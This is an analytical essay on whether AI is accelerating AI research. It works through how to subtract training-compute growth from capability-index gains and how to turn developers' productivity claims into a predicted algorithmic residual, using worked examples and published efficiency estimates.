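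Runs that a developer abandons are different because the released model need not contain anything from them. They are part of research compute, which is much larger than the compute used for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending rather than operations, and experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

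A hypothetical example shows how these choices affect the residual. In one year, a developer's flagship model uses 100 units of compute for pretraining, 1 for reinforcement learning, 10 for teacher models and synthetic data, and 50 for abandoned runs. A year later, the developer's flagship uses 200 units for pretraining, 100 for reinforcement learning, 200 for teacher models and synthetic data, and 100 for abandoned runs. The index rises 15 points, and a tenfold increase in compute is again assumed to add 10.

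| What the analyst counts | Compute, year 1 → year 2 | Growth | Points from compute | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100 → 200 | 2.0× | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| And reinforcement learning | 101 → 300 | 3.0× | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| And teachers and synthetic data | 111 → 500 | 4.5× | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| And abandoned runs | 161 → 600 | 3.7× | 5.7 | 9.3 |

The residual ranges from 8.5 to 12 points depending on which compute is counted. Counting more doesn't always lower it, because compute for abandoned runs grew more slowly than the rest. The best choice for the test is probably to count everything up to and including teacher models and synthetic data. These operations improve the released model directly, so a gain from doing more of them isn't a gain from better research. The estimated capability gain from a tenfold increase in compute must come from models whose compute was counted in the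 same way. Even then, there is no set rule for how much of a teacher's compute to assign to each model when it trains several.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Yet Ho and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about 13 points on the public index.

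Suppose that GPT-5 took half the compute. Under the formula, compute then contributes minus 3 points, so the residual is 16 points, more than the whole rise. Over half a year, that is more than 30 points a year, about twice the total yearly rise of the industry's best models. A naive analyst might conclude that OpenAI's research had sped up enormously.

Epoch attributes the drop in compute to a change in method. It estimates that reasoning models can match earlier models with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though this is a rough figure that varies with the benchmark. OpenAI applied the new post-training to a smaller model because it was under pressure from competitors and a larger model would have taken more time and experiments. The efficiency gain came largely from this one change in method, which a company can't repeat every six months.

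The comparison also assigns the gain to the wrong period. OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model, in December 2024, before GPT-4.5, and Ho and colleagues gave it 2.28. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is much smaller than GPT-4.5. So OpenAI already had a more efficient method when it released GPT-4.5, and measuring from GPT-4.5 counts that earlier gain as progress made in 2025. From o1 to GPT-5, capability rose by about 9 points in eight months, or some 13 points a year, which is close to the industry's normal pace.

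Epoch estimates from press reports of OpenAI's projections that the company's total spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Some of GPT-5's gain may therefore have come from extra experiments, and the test leaves that part of the gain in the residual.

Comparing models from different companies can give even stranger results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 240 million-fold, in a year, and doubts that the difference reflects genuine progress.

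The distortion could also reverse if OpenAI has returned to larger training runs. The same subtraction would then show its residual shrinking, even if the company's research was going as fast as before. Epoch expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but its list has no figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

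An estimate can be badly wrong and still serve the test. Suppose that an analyst overestimates every model's compute by the same factor *c*. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the true amounts at two dates, the estimated growth is

log(*c* × *F*₂) − log(*c* × *F*₁) = log *F*₂ − log *F*₁

An analyst who assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure is 20% for every training run will overestimate the compute of each run by a factor of two. The estimated growth in compute will still be correct, because the constant factor cancels.

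If the factor changes between the two dates, it does not cancel out of the result. For example, if utilisation rises from 30% to 45% in a year but the analyst assumes 40% at both dates, the estimate misses a 1.5-fold increase in compute and wrongly adds 1.8 points to the residual. Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilisation has been rising, but the data were poor and it left the effect out of its main analysis of compute growth. More reinforcement learning would lower average utilisation, so an outsider can't be sure of the direction of the error.

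Separate errors for each model do not cancel either. Suppose two models a year apart both have Epoch's best grade, "Confident", and their errors are independent. If the estimates show fivefold growth in compute, the 90% interval for the true growth is about 1.1-fold to 24-fold. That is an error of nearly 7 points either way, more than the 5 points that doubling the speed of research added to the residual in the first invented example. Comparing models three years apart reduces the error to a little over 2 points a year, but a developer's claim may concern only the last few months.

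Comparing the residuals before and after AI began to help can remove some errors in estimated compute growth, depending on whether the analyst uses the difference or the ratio. Suppose the true residual rises from 5 points a year to 10, and the analyst attributes 2 points too many to compute in both periods. The estimates are then 3 and 8, so the increase of 5 is right, but the ratio is 2.7 instead of 2. If the analyst makes the mistake only in the later period, the estimates are 5 and 8, and both the increase and the ratio are too small. A mistake in only one period is quite likely when developers change their training methods around the time AI starts to speed up their work, as they did with reinforcement learning.

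### What an auditor could settle

Outsiders are learning more about how much compute the companies have. In 2026, Epoch AI introduced a dataset on compute usage at five leading laboratories, and Denain and Wu expect share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic to bring further disclosures. But these sources mostly cover company-wide compute. If a company's compute triples while the share for final training runs falls from 20% to 10%, compute for those runs grows only 1.5-fold. An outsider who sees only the total would overestimate the growth by a factor of two, or 3 index points.

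An auditor with the training records could look up, rather than guess, how many tokens each run processed, how many parameters were active, how long the chips ran and at what utilisation, and which models generated data for which others. Complete records should remove most of the error in counting compute, but the auditor would still have to choose what to include, and could report the residual under several choices. Training logs alone don't show why a run became more efficient.

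Developers could give outsiders much of this information. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers and engineers to report their compute usage consistently, so that others can separate the effect of scale from the effect of new algorithms. A company that regards the absolute figure as a trade secret could instead state how many times more compute each flagship model took than the one before, and what the count includes. That would be enough, because a constant factor cancels out.

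## Separating efficiency gains from compute

For the third step of the test, the subtraction, Ho and colleagues provide a single equation:

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

With logarithms to base ten, the slope *k* is the number of index points that a tenfold increase in compute adds when the training method stays the same. (The growth-accounting formula called this number *b*.) Here *b* is the quality of the method, including its data, and it rises over time as research improves the method. Between two dates a year apart,

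rise in capability = *k* × log(growth in compute) + rise in *b*

The rise in *b* is the algorithmic residual. To convert it into efficiency, the analyst works out how much extra compute would have added the same number of points:

efficiency gain = 10^(residual / *k*)

The illustrative figures from the discussion of compute estimates serve as a baseline. The index rises 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and training compute grows fivefold a year. Compute therefore explains 10 × log10(5), or about 7 points, which leaves a residual of 8. Those 8 points are equivalent to an efficiency gain of 10^0.8, or about 6.3-fold a year. As a check, the full 15-point rise is equivalent to using 10^1.5, or about 31.6 times as much compute. The developer used only five times as much, and 31.6 / 5 is about 6.3.

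If compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, as it may have for the best models, the same 15 points imply an efficiency gain of 31.6 / 1.6, or about 20-fold.

### What ten times the compute is worth

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained four models of different sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute alone. The average slope is 0.168 units on the paper's scale per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points, which is close to the illustrative 10.

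The three families have different slopes, however. Ho and colleagues also drew one line through every model with known compute, and its slope is steeper than all three. The table applies each slope to the baseline case.

| Source of the slope | Points per tenfold compute | Points from compute | Residual | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 37× |
| Average of the three families | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 8.5× |
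| First Llama family | 9.9 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 6.5× |
| Baseline case | 10.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.3× |
| Llama 2 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.6× |
| All models together | 12.1 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 3.5× |

The residual in points changes by a factor of 1.6 from top to bottom, but the efficiency gain changes by a factor of ten, because a low *k* both leaves more points in the residual and makes each point equivalent to more compute.

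If research went twice as fast in the baseline case, a year would bring two gains of 6.3-fold, or about 40-fold. Using the Llama 3.1 slope instead of the baseline slope gives a 37-fold gain with no change in the research. An analyst who takes *k* from one set of models for the earlier period and from another set for the later one could therefore find a doubling of research speed that never happened, or miss a real one.

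Using the same *k* for both periods removes most of this error. If the true residual doubles from 8 points to 16, an analyst who assumes *k* is 6.6 points per tenfold increase will calculate a ratio of 1.8, and one who assumes 12.1 will calculate 2.2. Uncertainty about *k* therefore affects estimates of how fast efficiency improves much more than conclusions about whether its pace has changed.

### Regressions on past models

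The first such estimates were for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 models in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI objected that such a result depends on the performance level the new models have to match. An early design can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little, but it might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard level, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. The choice of level could change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten.

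Epoch instead fitted a regression to about a hundred models that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. The equation came from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as compute and data grow. Epoch estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or grew 2.5-fold a year (1.4-fold to 8-fold). It attributed about 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets.

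*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by a team that Ho also led, extended this approach to language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured performance by how well a model predicts text, not by benchmarks of skill. Epoch AI lists the estimated efficiency gain as threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The regression assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. But a large model may do well because it had more compute or because its developer was better at training, and the regression cannot separate these two causes. Parker Whitfill, another researcher on algorithmic progress, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch's newsletter called the objection potentially devastating.

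The newer regression by Ho and colleagues uses their capability scores instead of text prediction. They first fit *k* within the Llama families. Then they calculate *b* for each model by subtracting *k* × log(compute) from its score, and fit a line to *b* over time for the models that set capability records. They found that *b* rises 0.297 units a year, or about 7 ECI points, which implies that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The 95% intervals for the separate families run from no improvement to 50-fold. When they fit the line to the models with the highest *b* instead of the highest scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

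Only twelve models determine *k* in that calculation, so Ho and colleagues also estimated it from a larger set. Fitting a single line through all models gives an estimate of 2.7-fold a year for the record-setting models, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.5. They warn that the line's slope is probably too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line that ignores dates attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute.

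Adding the release date to the regression to address this problem raises the estimate to 20-fold, with an interval from 7 to 40 that doesn't overlap the earlier one. A regression can separate two causes only to the extent that they vary independently, and compute and release date have mostly risen together. Many different combinations of a compute effect and a time effect therefore fit the scores almost equally well. The reported intervals each assume that the chosen equation is right, so they don't include the disagreement between equations.

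### Equal capability and equal compute

Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, without any equation for compute. They grouped models of roughly equal capability, meaning those whose scores lay within 0.3 units of one another, or about 7 ECI points. In each group, they selected the first model to reach that level and each later model that used less compute than all the earlier ones. The slope of a line through these models is the yearly fall in the compute required to reach that level.

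The median rate was about tenfold, but the groups ranged from twofold to 400-fold. Models with scores between 0.9 and 1.2 gave a threefold rate, while those between 1.2 and 1.5 gave a 400-fold rate. No plausible theory of research predicts progress more than a hundred times faster at one level than at the next. Each group has six to twelve models, and only some of them lie on the line, so the slope can be determined by one unusually inefficient early model or one later model trained with unusually little compute.

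Efficiency gains can also be estimated by holding compute roughly constant and measuring how fast capability rises. Ho and colleagues grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of 1.4 of a chosen amount and measured how fast the best score in the group rose. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, or between 9 and 10 ECI points, and the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the median is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about ninefold a year. That agrees reasonably well with the other methods, though Ho and colleagues trust these direct comparisons less than their main estimate.

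### Catching up and pushing ahead

The highest widely discussed estimate of yearly efficiency gains comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. He combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score threshold, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. When he averaged the rates and gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted more, he got 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

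A critic suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. When the researcher dropped both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The subtraction uses logarithms, and on that scale the average fell by only 7%. The gap between the average and the median is much larger, and so are the differences between thresholds. The rate was twofold at a score of 50 but almost 30,000-fold at 45. Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute. The researcher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

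This method measures how fast others can catch up with a level of capability that some model has already reached. Later developers know that the level is attainable, may have learned something about how the first developer reached it, and can train a smaller model on the better model's output. A claim that AI has accelerated a leading company's research is about moving the frontier, which means reaching a level that no model has reached, without a stronger model to copy.

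Using a catch-up rate for the frontier leads to a contradiction in the baseline case. A 60-fold efficiency gain would add 17.8 points, more than the entire yearly rise of 15, even before counting compute. The figures are consistent only if a tenfold increase in compute adds about 6 points, slightly less than the lowest of the Llama estimates.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly efficiency gain | Interval or range |
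|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ImageNet | About 100 image models | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, one line through all models | Record scores | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, slope from Llama families | Record scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, equal capability | Cheapest models at each level | 10× (median) | 2–400× across groups |
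| Ho and colleagues, compute and date together | Models with known compute | 20× | 7–40× |
| MIRI researcher | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2–200× for his best guess of 20× |

The estimates differ partly because researchers counted different things. Studies of text prediction leave out post-training, which has improved benchmark scores a great deal since 2024. If reasoning methods brought a one-time tenfold efficiency gain, spreading it over two years would multiply each year's rate by 3.2. That alone would turn a threefold annual rate into one of nine or ten.

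Model selection accounts for more of the apparent efficiency gain. A trend line through the models with the lowest training compute so far at each benchmark score is likely to include some whose compute was underestimated, since that error makes a model look more efficient. The line is steeper still if the first model on it used more compute than necessary. Reasoning models can also reach a given score with less training compute by using more compute per answer, in which case the fall in training compute overstates the saving.

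Epoch AI's survey of these estimates, from early 2026, gives its author's best guess as tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though the author says the number might change from day to day. In the baseline case, the ends of that interval correspond to 3 and 17 points a year. That range is too wide for anyone to detect a speedup by comparing a developer's residual with the published rates. The residual has to be compared with the same developer's residual from an earlier period, calculated by the same method.

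### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

The statistical estimates leave open where gains of this size could have come from. Epoch's survey compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If training efficiency had improved tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. They put older components back into a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the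 same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Most of the components made little difference. A newer activation function (the operation each artificial neuron applies to its input) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order cut it by 1.44. The choice between common schedules for the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each step, changed it by less than 5%. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, cut it by 1.67. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where and how the network rescales its internal signals.

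Gundlach and colleagues also found that reverting four components at once reduced efficiency 1.33-fold, less than the 3.55-fold loss they would get by multiplying the results of reverting each one separately. They suspect that a single old component does extra harm in a modern system because it doesn't suit the other components. Adding up a company's separately tested improvements could overestimate the total for the same reason.

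Small improvements therefore couldn't explain the 22,000-fold gain, and the team turned to the change of design itself. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted curves of the form

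loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the assumed minimum loss, which no model can go below because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks with compute. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Since the Transformer's loss falls faster, its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reduce the removable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later components hardly changed it.

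The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold efficiency gain. A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7. Many developers had followed an OpenAI rule that put most additional compute into larger models, until a DeepMind paper showed in 2022 that they should increase the amount of data equally fast. Like the move to Transformers, this correction matters more in larger runs. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, which is 6.5 times smaller than the target.

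That total depends heavily on the extrapolation, which reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments. If the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger, with the curve held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total becomes 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. Revisions to the experiments also changed the total. Epoch's survey describes an earlier version of the work with a rate of 2.23-fold a year, which compounds to nearly 7,000-fold over eleven years, while the revised rate is 2.1-fold. In most of these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, so that finding is more secure than the total.

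### The case for a much lower rate

Steven Byrnes used these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to argue that the core learning algorithm has improved very little. He estimates that the efficiency gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data, is less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He attributes perhaps threefold to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold to the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another twofold to techniques they did not test. He adds that he wrote the piece quickly and has never trained a language model.

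Some well-informed people believe in much higher rates than Byrnes does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that such estimates involve double counting. If a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, engineers may work to bring it back to 60%. The company could then count the recovery as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain while also counting the new chips at full value. The four-step test avoids this error if the analyst counts the operations that the chips actually performed, because utilisation then affects the compute estimate and not the residual.

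Byrnes checks the argument against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 spent on GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this drop could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed for training. Together they give a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. However, the split is a guess that fits the total, and a model of GPT-2's size would benefit little from improvements that mainly help large training runs.

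People who replied to Byrnes raised several objections:

- One commenter argued that post-training belongs in any measure of efficiency, since it lets a small model match a much larger one on benchmarks.
- Another listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments had left out, including an optimiser that might be worth twofold by itself. A member of Gundlach's team answered that the study had deliberately stopped at 2023.
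- A third pointed out that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* covered models of many sizes in each period after 2018. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should have found no progress.

After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. He also agreed that models trained with the same compute have become much better, partly through data and partly through algorithms, and said the dispute is over the amounts. The third objection weakens his explanation of the older estimates, but the commenter who raised it conceded that the regression is very noisy because compute and date are so closely correlated in the data.

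Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Byrnes's 30% covers only the core learning algorithm, while the algorithmic residual also includes data and post-training, so 30% is not an estimate of the residual. If it were, efficiency would add only 1.1 points a year in the baseline case and compute would add 7, leaving almost half of the 15 points unexplained. To close the gap, a tenfold increase in compute would have to add more than 18 points, about one and a half times the steepest slope Ho and colleagues found.

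### Why scale dependence breaks the subtraction

The subtraction assumes that better methods raise *b* and do not change *k*. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, each improvement then raises the line by the same amount everywhere. The change from LSTMs to Transformers made the line steeper instead. A developer who adopts such a method gets some of the benefit at once and the rest only as its training runs grow. An analyst who keeps using the old slope will count that delayed benefit in the residual each year, even if research has stopped.

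Suppose a tenfold increase in compute added 10 points under the old method and adds 14 under the new one. Over the next year, the developer makes no further discoveries and its compute grows fivefold. Since log₁₀ 5 is about 0.7, the index rises 14 × 0.7, or 9.8 points. The analyst subtracts 10 × 0.7, or 7 points, and reports a residual of 2.8. In the analyst's terms, efficiency has improved 1.9-fold, even though the method did not change during the year.

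Gundlach and colleagues give a real example of the same effect. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute was used to train them. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of Transformers without the mixture of experts. Both results are correct, so an efficiency growth rate is meaningful only if the analyst names the older method used as the reference.

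In this test, a change in compute growth could look like a change in research speed. Suppose the true slope in the baseline case is 14 points, but the analyst still assumes 10. Compute then explains 9.8 of the 15 points and research explains 5.2, but the analyst measures a residual of 8. The table shows what happens if compute growth changes.

| Growth in compute | True gain from research | Rise in index | Analyst subtracts | Measured residual |
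|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 5.2 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Tenfold | 5.2 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| None | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| None, with research 1.5 times as fast | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |

When compute growth rises from fivefold to tenfold, the analyst finds a false speedup of 1.15. To find a false doubling this way, the analyst would need a residual of 16 points, and compute would have to grow 500-fold in a year. The opposite error is easier to make. If compute stops growing, research appears to have slowed by a third, and even a real speedup of 1.5 leaves the residual slightly lower than before. The test could therefore miss a real acceleration when a developer switches from larger training runs to better methods.

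The size of the effect today depends on whether recent improvements have steepened the line. The clearest evidence concerns the move to Transformers, which happened years before any period that someone would compare in 2026. Changes to the Transformer after 2017 barely affected the slope in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and the newest of the three Llama families has the lowest *k*, the opposite of a steepening trend. Neither result is much evidence about large models trained with reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI cites experiments in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms did change the slope of the training curve. But Epoch also notes that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which scale dependence can't explain but better data might.

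Ho and colleagues wanted to test for scale dependence but lacked data on leading models trained at about the same time with very different amounts of compute. A developer could supply the missing number by training models of several sizes with its current method and again with last year's. The two series would directly show the slope for each method and how much of the gain appears only in the largest runs. Outsiders mostly see finished flagship models, which differ in both method and compute, so they have to take *k* from other companies' models.

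## What residual a claimed speedup predicts

Step four of the test predicts the new residual by multiplying the old residual by the research speedup that the developer claims. In the baseline case, a speedup of 2 raises the residual from 8 points a year to 16. But developers seldom publish a research speedup. They publish how much code AI writes, how much research it leads, how often it completes tasks and how much more productive their staff feel. Most of these figures can't be converted into the speedup that the test needs.

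### Code, automation levels and task success

The share of code that AI writes is probably the least useful figure. On Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. AI makes code easy to produce, so people ask for a lot of code they would never have bothered to write themselves.

The total amount of code is a slightly better measure. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code, and in July METR (2026) tried to estimate what that meant for researchers' productivity. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier replacement. If code is a poor replacement for other research work, with an elasticity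 of about 0.5, researchers must be writing code at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. They then spend most of their time on other work, and their labour uplift is 2.75.

These numbers apply to a researcher who used to spend half the week on code. That researcher's uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.8, at an elasticity of 1 and about 3.1 at an elasticity of 3, so the elasticity matters surprisingly little. The starting share matters more. At an elasticity of 1, a researcher who used to spend a fifth of the week on code has an uplift of only 8^0.2, or 1.5. All these figures also assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which Greenblatt's point about easily produced code makes doubtful.

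The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, rates research work in general on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records.

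The index shows that the way Anthropic works has changed, but it doesn't predict a residual, because the 26% figure doesn't determine an uplift. If Claude had completely taken over 26% of the staff's former work, and they had spent the time they saved on the rest, they would get 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as much done. But the true uplift could be close to 1, because supervision takes time and some of the work that Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. It could also be much larger than 1.35, because Claude may speed up the tasks on which it only collaborates. The same calculation with 90% would give an uplift of 10, which is hardly believable for work that people still direct closely.

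OpenAI's November report found that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) reports that success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the improvement may not come from better models.

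An agent's success rate, even if measured perfectly, isn't enough to calculate how much time researchers save. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, only slightly less than by hand. At 46% it is 2.1 hours, an uplift of 1.4 on such tasks. If briefing and checking take a full hour, the uplift at 46% is only 1.15, and at 23% using the agent takes longer on average than doing the task by hand.

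AI agents' reliability falls quickly as tasks get longer. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from capability scores to METR's time horizon gives a length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam takes this as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much AI can do in real research. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because the tasks differ and METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, which can be much longer than an expert needs. Still, an analyst shouldn't infer a research speedup from rising benchmark scores. That inference would also be circular, since the test uses those scores to check the speedup.

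### What OpenAI's output figures allow

OpenAI's November report includes one figure of the kind the test uses. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, which combines public benchmarks with its own benchmarks, has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. OpenAI compared this with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found on the public index.

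The two figures don't support a research speedup of 1.3, which is the ratio of the residuals (9.4 and 7) after subtracting 7 points from each figure for fivefold growth in training compute. The two indices use different benchmarks, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models score higher on its own version. Epoch's trend also covers the best models of every developer and overlaps in time with OpenAI's. Neither slope describes OpenAI before agents did much of its research.

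OpenAI's report also has no heading on the compute used to train each model. If OpenAI's training compute grew tenfold a year, it would explain 10 of the 16.4 points and leave 6.4, slightly less than the 7 in the comparison. If it grew 1.6-fold, it would explain 2 points and leave 14.4, about twice the comparison's 7. The same slope is therefore compatible with either a slight slowdown or a doubling. An outsider would need the slope of OpenAI's index for an earlier period, and the growth in training compute for both periods, to calculate a predicted and an actual residual.

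OpenAI has since released a second series that could be more useful, the log-perplexity of its base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained. Log-perplexity is essentially the loss on unseen text, so lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to improve with GPT-5.3.

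If the compute for each base model were known, an analyst could use a scaling law to work out how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the new score. Dividing that amount by the actual compute would give the efficiency gain in pretraining. Without the compute figures, the scores don't show how much efficiency improved. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, for instance, have similar scores. If GPT-5.5's pretraining took a fifth as much compute as GPT-4.5's, efficiency improved fivefold, but if it took the same amount, efficiency didn't improve. The series also leaves out post-training, which on Mowshowitz's reading accounts for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. OpenAI also admits that its set of test text is small.

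### From labour uplift to research speedup

Labour uplift is the one common claim that an analyst can convert, but only after settling what the developer means by it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a fourfold gain in productivity, and Greenblatt complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what that meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, he lists several possibilities:

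- Serial uplift: a company with AI gets as much done as it would if all its staff worked four times as fast, without AI, at everything from coding to meetings.
- Parallel uplift: it gets as much done as it would with four times as many similar staff and no AI.
- Uplift on current work: without AI, it would take four times as long to do exactly what it did last week.

Serial uplift, where the same people work faster, is worth the most. A team four times as large has to coordinate more and can't finish a chain of dependent steps four times as soon. Uplift on current work can greatly overstate the benefit, because that work includes tasks people did only because AI made them easy. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55.

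OpenAI polls its staff about parallel uplift. In one poll, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. If the engineer were as productive as the researcher, that would mean an uplift of at least 2. A mid-career engineer probably adds less than that to a senior researcher's work, so the result is compatible with the uplift of 1.7 implied by the median headcount that staff would give up for their agents.

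Greenblatt's equation then converts serial uplift into research speedup. With research compute fixed, it reduces to

research speedup = uplift^0.55

An uplift of 2 gives a speedup of 1.46. The exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, add up to 1, so quadrupling both inputs would make research four times as fast. Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible and says the choice makes a large difference.

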